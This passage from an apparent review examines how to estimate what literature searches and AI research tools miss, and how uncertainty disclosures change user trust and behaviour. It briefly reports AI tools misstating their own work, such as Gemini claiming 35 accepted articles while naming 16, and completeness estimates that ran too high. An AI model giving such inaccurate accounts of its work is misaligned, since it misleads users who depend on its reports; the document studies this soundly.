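| Apply the same test to documents already read in the program's order | 0.95% | 17% on average |
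| Estimate the total from a sample at the start | 39.67% | Most often none |
| Stop after 50 irrelevant documents in a row | 39% | 41% on average |

The second rule treats the latest documents as if they were a random sample of the unread ones. This is usually cautious, because the program shows the most promising documents first, so the unread ones are probably less relevant.

Estimating the number of relevant documents at the start works badly because a small error in either direction can make reviewers stop too early or read far more than they need to. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen give the example of 20,000 documents, of which 500 are relevant, and an initial sample of 1,000. Reviewers who aim for 95% of the estimated total will stop too early 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, the estimate will be so high that they never reach their goal and read everything.

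Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026), in *When to stop reviewing*, got similar results from 35,000 simulated screenings of five collections with a program called ASReview. Estimating the total from an initial sample was reliable in only 2% of the simulations, though by a stricter standard that required finding every relevant study. No fixed share of a collection would be enough, since reviewers had to read an average of 3% of one collection and 77% of another to find everything.

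Lewis and colleagues' rule is like a known-item check, but its list of known items is representative of the collection. Before the review begins, someone reads randomly chosen documents until they have found a fixed number of relevant ones. The main review then continues until it has found enough of these. The table shows how many it must find for 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%.

| Relevant documents in the random sample | Number the review must find | Share |
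|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 100% |
| 22 | 21 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 158 | 135 | 85% |
| 457 | 380 | 83% |

If recall were 80%, the chance of finding all 14 documents in the smallest sample would be 0.8^14, or about 4.4%. With a sample of 50, reviewers who stopped after finding 40 would have recall below 80% more than half the time, even though 40 is 80% of the sample.

Finding the sample can take a lot of work. In one topic that Lewis and colleagues tested, only about 0.24% of documents were relevant, so a random sample with 14 relevant documents would contain more than 5,700 documents in all. A larger sample can still save work overall, because the review doesn't have to find every relevant document in it. In another topic, the most reading that any of 100 runs required was 14 times as much with 14 relevant documents in the sample as with 30.

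Some newer stopping rules don't aim for a level of recall. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) proposes weighing the cost of more reading against its expected value for the decision that the review will inform. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* tests two rules that stop once the documents contain enough information for a conclusion. In reviews of diagnostic tests, these two rules greatly reduced the amount of reading and usually led to the same conclusion as all the evidence. Someone who used such rules would still need a separate estimate of how much they had missed.

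### Comparing two searches

If two searches find many of the same documents, there may be few left to find. Ecologists use the same reasoning to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into a Danish fjord. For searches, the formula is:

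estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / overlap

Here, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of relevant documents that each search found. Suppose the first search finds 60, the second finds 50, and 30 of these documents appear in both. The second search found half of the first search's documents, so its recall is probably about 50%, and there should be about 100 relevant documents in total. Together, the searches found 80 of them.

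*Use of the capture-recapture technique* applies this method to publications found in Medline and by hand searching. It recommends a version by Chapman for small samples, because the simple formula is biased:

estimated total = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (overlap + 1) − 1

With the same figures, Chapman's formula gives a total of 99, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84 to 115. The two searches' combined recall would then be between 70% and 95%.

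The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the searches tend to find the same documents. Both formulas assume that finding a document in one search doesn't change its chance of turning up in the other. This may be roughly true of Medline and hand searching, which missed articles for different reasons. People overlooked articles when searching by hand, while Medline searches missed them because of how they were indexed.

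The assumption can fail even when neither search influences the other. Imagine 50 papers that any search has an 80% chance of finding and 50 that it has a 20% chance of finding. Each search will find about 50 papers, and about 34 will be in both. Together the searches will have found about 66 of the 100 papers, but the formula gives an estimated total of 74, which puts their combined recall at 90%.

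Documents that neither search can reach make the error worse. Al Kalbani and colleagues did not estimate recall from overlap in the Spanish plume test, but their results are enough to show what would have happened. Codex found 42 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common (42 + 40 − 57). The formula therefore gives a total of at most:

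42 × 40 / 25 ≈ 67

The smallest possible overlap, 25, gives the lowest recall estimate. The two tools would then have found 57 of an estimated 67 articles, or 85%. With an overlap of 30, they would have found 52 of an estimated 56, or 93%. But there were actually 102 articles, so the tools' true combined recall was at most 56%, and the estimate would have been at least 29 percentage points too high.

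Two independent searches would have shared only about 16 articles, but these used the same model and prompt. A tool built on a different model might have overlapped less with Codex, but it would still have met many of the same obstacles. The formula can only estimate how many documents both searches had some chance of finding.

The estimated total can also be much too high. This happens when one search covers mostly older papers and the other mostly newer ones, because the two will have few papers in common even if each has found nearly everything from its period. If they have none in common, the formula divides by zero.

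Researchers have used overlap to estimate what systematic reviews missed. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews* describes a surgery review that included 40 articles and had missed an estimated 3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 6. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) estimated that a review had 49 articles to find at the full-text stage, but wanted more research before anyone used such estimates to decide when to stop searching.

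With three or more searches, researchers can use statistical models that allow for some dependence between the searches, but the estimate depends on the model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two models applied to the same review of stent research. One estimated that 82 articles were missing, and the other 127. Neither model could account for articles that all the searches were bound to miss.

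### Extrapolating from the rate of new finds

A search usually finds fewer new documents as it goes on. If the decline is regular, a searcher can project how many more it would find. Suppose someone reads results in batches of 100 and finds 40 relevant papers in the first batch, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. Each batch yields half as many as the one before, so *q* is 0.5 in this formula:

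estimated total = finds in the first batch / (1 − *q*) = 40 / 0.5 = 80

The searcher has found 70 of an estimated 80 papers, so estimated recall is about 88%. A discovery curve, which plots the total found against the number read, would level off at 80.

Projecting a discovery curve forward assumes that the rate of new finds will keep declining in the same way. In one of the collections that Kempny and colleagues tested, a simulated reviewer had to read 61% of the documents to get from one relevant study to the next. A discovery curve would have been flat for most of that review and then risen again.

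More importantly, a curve levels off at the number of documents the search can reach. In the earlier example, a tool that put "remote work" in every query could find at most 50 of the 400 papers on working from home, but its curve would suggest a recall of nearly 100%.

*ScholarQuest (2026)*, a test of AI tools that search for academic papers, states this limit explicitly. Its developers looked for papers missing from their answer lists by trying other search terms and following citations. They stopped after a full round in which they had checked every candidate and had no leads left. Even then, they described the lists as saturated only for a fixed set of literature.

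At least one AI research tool, Undermind, has shown users an estimate based on a discovery curve. Singapore Management University Libraries advises users to always check the estimated share of relevant articles found, and to consider extending the search if it is low, such as 10%. The UBC Wiki gives an example in which Undermind reported that a search was between 87% and 100% complete, and describes such a result as worth the cost of a subscription. In *Undermind.ai platform has been revamped with the Undermind projects feature* (Tay, 2026), the librarian Aaron Tay describes a new interface that runs several searches in one project. He doesn't mention the estimate, but the older version of Undermind was still available in May 2026.

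*Undermind.ai* (Tay, 2024), an earlier review of the tool, describes how the company checked its searches. The company took searches that Undermind predicted would find nothing more, compared their results with Google Scholar's, and used the overlap to estimate recall. Undermind had found practically everything that Google Scholar found, so its estimated recall was close to 100%.

This estimate is weak evidence of completeness because it assumes that the two searches are independent. If Google Scholar finds ten papers and Undermind finds the same ten, the formula puts Undermind's recall at 100%, however many papers both missed. The company also made the comparison when Undermind searched the full text of arXiv papers. Undermind later switched to searching titles and abstracts in Semantic Scholar, which covers far more papers, but a title and abstract might not reveal that a paper is relevant.

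Tay also compared the estimates with published systematic reviews and was amazed by how accurate they were, but gave no figures. For one search, on creativity and dyslexia, Undermind estimated it had found about 90% of the relevant papers. After Tay extended the search, it had found six of the nine studies in a published meta-analysis, and Tay believed the other three were in Semantic Scholar. A search with 90% recall would find six or fewer of nine studies only about 5% of the time. This suggests the estimate was too high, but one small test can't show how accurate the estimates usually are.

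Undermind's more recent *AI built for scientific literature* reports the tool's actual recall, which averaged 73% of relevant papers within ten minutes across 23 research goals. Four set-ups that used OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search found between 29% and 39%. This is good evidence that Undermind finds more than a general web search, at least on these topics. The company would have to report the estimate for each search next to the recall it achieved to show whether users can rely on its estimates.

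SWIFT-Active Screener, a program for screening documents that a search has already found, also estimates recall. It bases the estimate on the number of irrelevant documents reviewers have read since recent relevant ones. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen found the approach promising but objected that it gives no measure of uncertainty.

### Closed collections and the open web

Drawing a random sample requires a list of everything that could be drawn. Lawyers can copy a company's files on a certain date, number them and choose some at random. Nobody has such a list of the web, and the web changes while a tool is searching it. Overlap estimates don't require a list, but the basic version needs what ecologists call a closed population, which Fewster (2015) defines as one with no births, deaths, immigration or emigration during the study. On the web, new pages appear, old ones vanish, and a site may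 allow one tool and block another.

If a tool lists the documents it rejected, they form a closed collection that can be sampled, but the sample can't reveal documents the tool never retrieved. In Lau and Golder's test, someone who checked every paper that Elicit had screened out would have found the 34 it wrongly rejected and calculated a recall of 70 out of 104, or 67%, when the true figure was 36%.

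Relevant documents can be too rare for random sampling to find, even in a closed collection, as Blair and Maron discovered with STAIRS. The problem would be far worse in Semantic Scholar, which had about 200 million papers in 2024.

Systematic reviewers avoid this problem by using a broad query to reduce a database to a few thousand records. Sampling can then show how many relevant records they missed during screening, but not how many the query missed. To estimate recall for the whole review, they need both figures:

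overall recall = recall of the query × recall of the screening

If the query found 80% of the relevant papers and the reviewers kept 95% of those, overall recall is 76%. A claim of 95% recall would be true only of the screening. The reviewers could estimate the screening's recall by sampling, but they would need another method, such as a known-item check, to estimate the query's recall.

Litigation is better suited to sampling, and lawyers have stronger reasons to do it. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review (2021)* describes sampling as the preferred method when a legal team needs a statistical guarantee. According to Lewis and colleagues, courts have sanctioned parties for missing their stated targets. The US Justice Department's antitrust division has a model agreement for technology-assisted review, but it covers only programs that finish learning before they select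 documents for lawyers to read. Lewis and colleagues attribute this restriction to a lack of valid stopping rules for programs that keep learning.

Lawyers may also want to avoid finding too much. A company that has to hand over 80% of the relevant documents to an opponent may not want its lawyers to find 90%.

Systematic reviewers have less guidance on when to stop. Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues (2024) report in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* that Cochrane's handbook described screening programs but did not recommend stopping early. PRISMA, a widely used reporting standard, asked reviewers to describe their automation tools but not to explain why they stopped. Callaghan and colleagues want reviewers to state their target recall and how confident they are that they reached it. They think reviewers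 who stop for lack of time or money should also explain how much they may have missed.

Many reviewers don't even report which stopping rule they used. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which a program had excluded some records automatically. Fifty-seven did not specify a stopping rule, including about 70% of the Cochrane reviews in this group. Only seven of the 96 discussed possible biases or limitations of excluding records this way.

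A second kind of check can reveal mistakes that a single rule misses. Kempny and colleagues describe a 2024 review in which the team read about 2,900 of 35,353 records, stopping after 100 irrelevant ones in a row. The team then checked the reference lists of its included studies and found more relevant studies among the records it hadn't read.

People who use AI research tools on the open web can use a similar method to set an upper limit on a tool's recall, without assuming that their searches are independent. If a tool finds 40 relevant papers and a second search finds 30 that the tool missed, at least 70 exist, so the tool's recall is at most 57% and could be much lower.

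## Which disclosures have changed what users believe or do?

An estimate of what a search missed is useful only if it changes what people believe about the search or what they do next. Researchers have tried showing people a recall figure, a measure of what they haven't read, and a count of new results. They have also tested many warnings that an AI's answer might be wrong. Some of those warnings worked well, but they may help less with omissions.

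### An invented recall figure

Hoenkamp and van Vugt told their 32 volunteers that they were evaluating a search engine with a new search strategy. Each task came with ten results and sometimes a pie chart of the search's recall. The chart showed recall of 10 to 30% in the low condition, 40 to 60% in the middle and 70 to 90% in the high. Volunteers had to explain what the chart meant before they started and copied it onto paper each time they saw it, so few can have overlooked it.

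The chart affected satisfaction in some conditions, mainly in tasks that called for every relevant document. In these tasks, when the results met the user's need, satisfaction with the documents averaged 9.0 on the 11-point scale if the chart showed low recall and 9.9 if it showed high recall. When the results didn't meet the need, seeing low recall made people less satisfied with the search engine.

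The chart had no significant effect on whether people wanted to continue searching. They wanted to continue 84% of the time when the results had not met the need and 29% of the time when they had. Someone who needs only one page can reasonably ignore the chart, but someone who needs every document should be much more willing to continue after seeing 10% than 90%. In tasks that required every document, about 45% of people wanted to continue even when the results supposedly met the need, so the percentage on the chart could have raised or lowered that share.

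Participants only answered yes or no on a questionnaire about whether they would continue, and nobody had to search any further. With 32 people spread over so many conditions, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Participants were not asked how much they thought the search had missed, so they may have disbelieved the chart, or believed it and not cared. They rated the chart fairly useful, which puzzled Hoenkamp and van Vugt, who suggested that people might need more time to get used to the idea.

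The result suggests that a recall figure can change how people feel about a search without making them search more. The figures affected satisfaction even though they had nothing to do with actual recall. This is a danger because a tool that always displayed a high figure might please its users without informing them any better.

A sincere estimate can also mislead people who believe it. In the Spanish plume test, the overlap between what Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research found could have suggested that together they had found 85% of the articles. An unaided guess of 60% would have been much closer to the truth.

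### Showing people what they haven't read

Dostert and Kelly's study, which asked people to estimate their recall, may be the clearest evidence of overconfidence among the studies described here. *ScentBar* (Umemoto, Yamamoto and Tanaka, 2016) reports that people in that study believed they had found about 51 to 60% of the relevant documents when they stopped searching, but their actual recall averaged less than 10%. Unlike Blair and Maron, Dostert and Kelly measured the error in people's estimates directly.

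Umemoto and colleagues built an interface called ScentBar to help people judge their search progress. It displays a bar beside the user's query and beside each of up to ten suggested queries. The bar's length shows the estimated amount of relevant information the user has yet to read in that query's top 100 results, so "missed" means retrieved but unread. The bars can point to documents that the user's own queries didn't find, but only if a suggested query would find them.

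To calculate the bars, the program divides the topic into aspects and estimates how important each one is. It then estimates how much the user has gained from reading:

gain = sum over aspects of importance × [1 − product of (1 − relevance) for each document read]

bar = gain after reading the query's top 100 results as well − gain so far

Suppose a search about smoking has two aspects, disease (importance 0.7) and cost (0.3). The user has read two documents, each with a relevance of 0.5 to disease and none to cost. The user's gain so far is 0.7 × (1 − 0.5²), or about 0.53. One more document like these would add only 0.09, but a document with a relevance of 0.5 to cost would add 0.15. If a query about each aspect offered one such document, the cost query would have the longer bar, even though disease is more important.

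Twenty-four people, nearly all of them students, each did two tasks with the bars and two without. For each task, they collected material for a thorough report on dinosaurs, depression, wedding dress codes or the symptoms of diabetes, and could stop when they felt that little important information was left. Recall averaged 7.8% without the bars and 9.3% with them, a barely significant difference. Assessors judged only the documents that participants had opened, so true recall was probably lower in both cases.

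The bars did not significantly change what people believed. After each task, participants rated how much relevant information they had left unexplored on a five-point scale. The average was 3.38 without the bars and 3.25 with them. The topic made much more difference:

| | Dinosaurs | Other three topics |
|---|---|---|
| Rated amount left unexplored, without bars | 4.58 | 2.97 |
| Rated amount left unexplored, with bars | 4.33 | 2.89 |
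| Recall, without bars | 7.6% | 7.8% |
| Recall, with bars | 8.8% | 9.5% |

People thought they had left far more unexplored about dinosaurs than about the other topics, although their recall was about the same. They were also much less satisfied with the quality of the dinosaur results. They may have judged how much was missing by the quality of the results they saw, which would explain why good results make people overconfident. But this is only one topic, and the amount of information left isn't quite the same as the number of documents left.

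Dinosaurs were also the topic on which the bars were least accurate, because the program counted merchandise and model skeletons as important aspects. On this topic, people with the bars rated their own searching as less efficient than people without them did. They also seemed to gain less from each extra minute, whereas on the other topics people seemed to gain more with the bars. The estimates for dinosaurs still correlated at 0.71 with the assessors' figures, compared with at least 0.82 for the other topics, so even a moderately accurate display may do harm. But only 12 people used the bars to search for dinosaurs, so the evidence of harm is weak.

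### Previewing new results

Qvarfordt, Golovchinsky and colleagues (2013), in *Looking Ahead*, tested a simpler display that requires no estimates of relevance. Before running a query, people could see how many of its results would be new, how many had come up before but not been opened, and how many they had already opened. With this preview, people spent more time writing queries, looked further down the results and found more distinct relevant documents.

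The preview could help people who stop searching because they keep seeing the same papers. If someone put "remote work" in every query, the preview would show them, before they ran the next one, that nearly all its results would be repeats. They could then try "telework" and see whether the number of new results went up.

However, new results aren't always relevant. Umemoto and colleagues found that the number of unopened results correlated only weakly with the amount of relevant information left in them, with a highest correlation of 0.33 across four topics. A preview of new results is therefore better at showing that a query repeats an earlier one than at showing how much relevant information the user still has to find.

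### Highlighting doubtful statements

Experiments on AI answers have mostly tested whether people can spot mistakes. In the first experiment of *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023), 90 people chose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. They used either an ordinary search engine or a tool based on GPT-3.5. The last task included a car whose cargo space the AI tool tended to get wrong. On that task, 47% of people with the AI tool chose the right car, compared with 93% of people with the search engine. The two groups rated their results about equally reliable.

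In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool based on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlighting on any measurement to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw green highlighting on the rest. On the task where the tool's first answer was likely to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose the right car, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting and 58% of those with both colours.

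Highlighting helped mainly by prompting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, only 2 of the 19 with plain text asked a meaningful follow-up, whether the tool's answer was right or wrong. With highlighting, 5 of 24 did so when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. People with highlighting also spent some extra time and made a few unnecessary queries. Their behaviour changed more clearly than their general opinion of the tool, since ratings of its reliability didn't change significantly.

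Highlighting may work less well in ordinary use than it did in this experiment. Spatharioti and colleagues chose a mistake for which the model's confidence was usually low, but models can also make mistakes with high confidence. They also gave the tool the correct measurements for every query in that task except the first, so people who asked again could get the right answer. Even then, more than 40% of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong car.

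Li and Aral found that adding highlighting to Google's AI Overviews lowered trust by 0.157 points on a seven-point scale. Trust fell further when the highlighting marked only doubtful statements, in orange, than when it also marked well-supported ones in green. People also clicked less and spent less time on the answers. Highlighting therefore doesn't always lead people to check. The people in this study may not have checked because, unlike the car buyers, they couldn't ask the tool another question and had no reference links to follow.

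### When warnings put people off good advice

A warning can do harm if it makes people reject correct answers as well as wrong ones. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025), 400 people answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jelly beans were in two jars. They answered each question on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

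One group saw the advice as GPT-4o wrote it, and three groups saw altered versions. The first version added a disclaimer asking people to verify the advice because the AI "may not have complete information about your context". The second highlighted in red the words to which the model had given a low probability. The third gave the reasoning without stating the answer, so people had to work it out themselves. The table shows what people did on the LSAT questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

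| Form of the advice | Followed advice that was right | Did not follow advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 44% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers made people significantly better at resisting wrong advice. They also seem to have made some people less likely to follow good advice, although that effect was not statistically significant. Whether they help overall depends on how often the advice is right. If it were right in half of the cases where it disagreed with the user, highlighting would raise the share of correct decisions from 55% to 57%. If it were right in nine out of ten, highlighting would lower the share from 64% to 53%. As models improve, this kind of warning could therefore do more harm than good.

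The disclaimer did best on the LSAT questions, where the ratio of good reliance to bad rose from 1.17 to 1.62. This was the only significant improvement in that ratio on either task. But each person saw the disclaimer only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes.

The loss was clearer in the estimation task, where the implicit version left out the final calculation and many people apparently didn't bother to do it. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who resisted unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

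None of the three alterations significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. The disclaimer helped somewhat, because with it, people who relied on wrong advice gained less confidence than those who relied on right advice.

The same problem could affect a literature report. A reader who becomes more suspicious of everything in it may reject some good papers, and that won't help them find the missing ones.

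### Explanations and sources

Many AI tools explain their answers and link to sources, which gives people something to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people each answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. They saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, and half of those answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

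| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Wanted to ask more when it was right | Wanted to ask more when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 71% | 65% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 28% | 28% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 34% | 47% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 13% | 26% |

(People agreed more with bare answers that were wrong because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.)

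Explanations made people agree with Theta more whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points and slightly increased agreement with right ones. Sources alone were therefore better for a tool that is wrong half the time. By these figures, sources with an explanation would be better if the tool were right more than about 57% of the time.

The last two columns may matter more for omissions. People wanted to ask a follow-up question about two-thirds of the time when they saw neither sources nor an explanation, and about a fifth of the time when they saw both. With both, they were also more confident in their own answers, even when Theta was wrong. Not asking more is reasonable if the question needs only a yes or no. But if a literature report has the same effect, people may be less interested in asking about other evidence when a tool has found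 some good papers.

Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a source. When the answer they were given was wrong, people were right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if sources were available but they opened none. People who open sources may be more careful anyway, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the links. Kim and colleagues used real links to mostly accurate pages, and links to inaccurate pages might not have helped.

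Li and Aral's result with broken links is less favourable. Reference links raised trust by only 0.091 points on the seven-point scale, and one bad link did not measurably reduce trust. The version with bad links usually differed from the valid one by a single link, so someone who opened one of the others would have found nothing wrong. The result therefore doesn't show how people would react to a list made up entirely of invented sources. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

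Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself (70% of the time) than when it didn't (83%). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, the answer was yes, but the explanation gave the country's population as 213 million out of about 430 million. An omission occasionally creates a contradiction too. In the Spanish plume test, Gemini reported accepting 35 articles but named only 16. The Brazil example suggests that many readers would miss the mismatch.

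### More detail about uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether it is better to tell people exactly which parts of an AI's answer are uncertain. In the study, 192 people each answered eight difficult medical questions, and the AI's answer was wrong for half of the questions. One group saw no information about uncertainty, while the other groups saw it for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word. Everyone could open links or search the web before deciding.

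More detailed information about uncertainty did not make people more careful. Those who saw uncertainty for each word agreed with the AI 73% of the time, compared with 67% for those who saw none. People who saw it for each step didn't agree with the AI significantly more often than those who saw none, but they checked less. They opened links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. People in every group answered between 62% and 66% of questions correctly, with no significant differences between groups.

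People who saw uncertainty for the whole answer or for each step were less confident in their own answers, but no more accurate. Those who saw it for each step also relied more on the AI and checked less. One of them said they didn't verify an answer because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". This person believed the answer was complete, although the display was about errors. It is only one remark, but it suggests that a detailed account of the evidence an AI has considered could make people less likely to look for evidence it hasn't.

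The displays differed in format as well as detail. The steps appeared as a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, while the words had a coloured background. The diagram itself may have led people to think they had seen enough. Villavicencio and colleagues also note that models often underestimate their own uncertainty, so even someone who read the displays correctly might have missed the wrong answers.

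### Why omissions are harder to expose

Highlighting can mark only what appears in a tool's answer. In the Spanish plume test, Claude's web interface found seven articles and missed 95 others. A perfect error detector would have marked none of the seven in red and might have coloured the whole list green.

Marking doubtful statements in red could even make users worse at judging what a report has missed. Some readers of mammograms seem to have treated an image with no marks as a sign that there was no cancer. People who are used to seeing red marks might likewise assume that a report without any is complete. The experiments on highlighting don't test this, but researchers could easily check by asking people to estimate recall with and without the marks.

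Correcting an omission also takes different work from correcting an error. The car buyers who asked again got the right measurement, but someone with an incomplete list of papers may need to search another database, try other search terms or log in through a library, and they can't tell from a red mark which of these would help.

The probability a model assigns to its words doesn't indicate whether it has missed papers either. It may assign very high probability to every word in its summary of one study and have no information about another that it never found. The main claims a tool could highlight to warn of missing papers are those about the literature as a whole, such as "no studies have examined this question" or "absolute consensus". It would have to base the warning on how well it had searched, rather than on how likely it was to choose those words.

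### Turning a gap into a statement

A coverage notice avoids part of this problem by stating the gap explicitly. It might list the databases a tool searched, the websites that blocked it and the terms it didn't try. Users can act on a statement such as "The American Meteorological Society's site refused our requests", as they can on a highlighted measurement. The experiment with fault trees gives some reason to expect such notices to help.

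In the same experiment, people underestimated the unnamed causes even after a warning that the list was probably incomplete. A tool's list of gaps might therefore help users address the gaps it names but leave them overconfident that there are no others.

A general warning that "this report may be incomplete" has a different weakness, because it is the same for every search. Cleo, the imaginary searcher who always guessed 70%, might switch to always guessing 40%, but still couldn't tell which searches had gone badly. A notice can help with that only if it changes with the quality of the search.

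General information may not change people's minds. Li and Aral gave 812 people an introduction to AI Overviews that covered their strengths and limitations, including bias and misinterpreted sources. On average, it had no significant effect on trust in the answers, and among people who had never used generative AI, trust went up. The introduction included more about the strengths than the limitations, so a blunter warning might have a different effect. Bo and colleagues' disclaimer did have an effect when people answered the LSAT questions, perhaps because it appeared with each piece of advice and included instructions on what to do.

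A notice that a search found few good results would at least vary from one search to another. But it could mean either that few relevant papers exist, in which case the user can stop, or that the search missed them, in which case the user should keep looking. The notice would be more useful if it also reported how many of the papers the user already knew about turned up in the same search. Finding nine out of ten known papers and little else suggests that the literature may be small, while finding two out of ten suggests that the search is poor.

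Any such notice also has to be accurate. A tool can report a blocked website as a fact, but it can only estimate recall, and the dinosaur searches suggest that people can do worse with a poor estimate than with none. Users are also more likely to notice a false report of a blocked site than a false claim of 90% recall, because they can visit the site.

The table compares the disclosures and their effects. "Unread" refers to documents that a search could return but the user had not opened.

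| Disclosure | Error or omission | Belief | Behaviour | Accuracy or recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented recall figure (Hoenkamp and van Vugt) | Omission | Satisfaction changed in some conditions; belief about recall not measured | No significant change in wish to continue | Not measured |
| Bars for missed information (Umemoto and colleagues) | Omission (unread only) | No significant change in rated amount left | Chose queries with more left to find | Recall rose from 7.8% to 9.3% |
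| Preview of new results (Qvarfordt and colleagues) | Omission (unread only) | No result given in the summary of the study | More time on queries; looked further down the results | Found more different relevant documents |
| Highlighted measurements (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Error | No significant change in rated reliability | More follow-up queries | Rose from 26% to 53–58% when the tool's first answer was likely to be wrong |
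| Disclaimer (Bo and colleagues) | Error | Confidence better matched to the advice on LSAT questions | Better balance of reliance on LSAT questions | No significant change |
| Highlighted words (Bo and colleagues) | Error | Rated the advice as less accurate and helpful | Resisted wrong advice more on LSAT questions; fully adopted good estimates less often | No significant change |
| Implicit answer (Bo and colleagues) | Error | Mixed effects on confidence | Resisted wrong advice more; used good estimates less; took longer | No significant change |
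| Explanations (Kim and colleagues) | Error | More confident | Agreed more with right and wrong answers; fewer follow-up questions | Rose when the AI was right, fell when it was wrong |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | Error | More confident | Agreed less with wrong answers; fewer follow-up questions | Rose by 6 points when the AI was right and 10 when it was wrong |
| Uncertainty for each word (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Error | No significant change in confidence | Agreed more with the AI | No significant change |
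| Uncertainty for each step (Villavicencio and colleagues) | Error | Less confident in own answers | Opened fewer links and searched less | No significant change |
| Reference links (Li and Aral) | Error | Trust rose by 0.091 points out of 7 | More clicks and more time | Not measured |
| Highlighted statements (Li and Aral) | Error | Trust fell by 0.157 points out of 7 | Fewer clicks and less time | Not measured |
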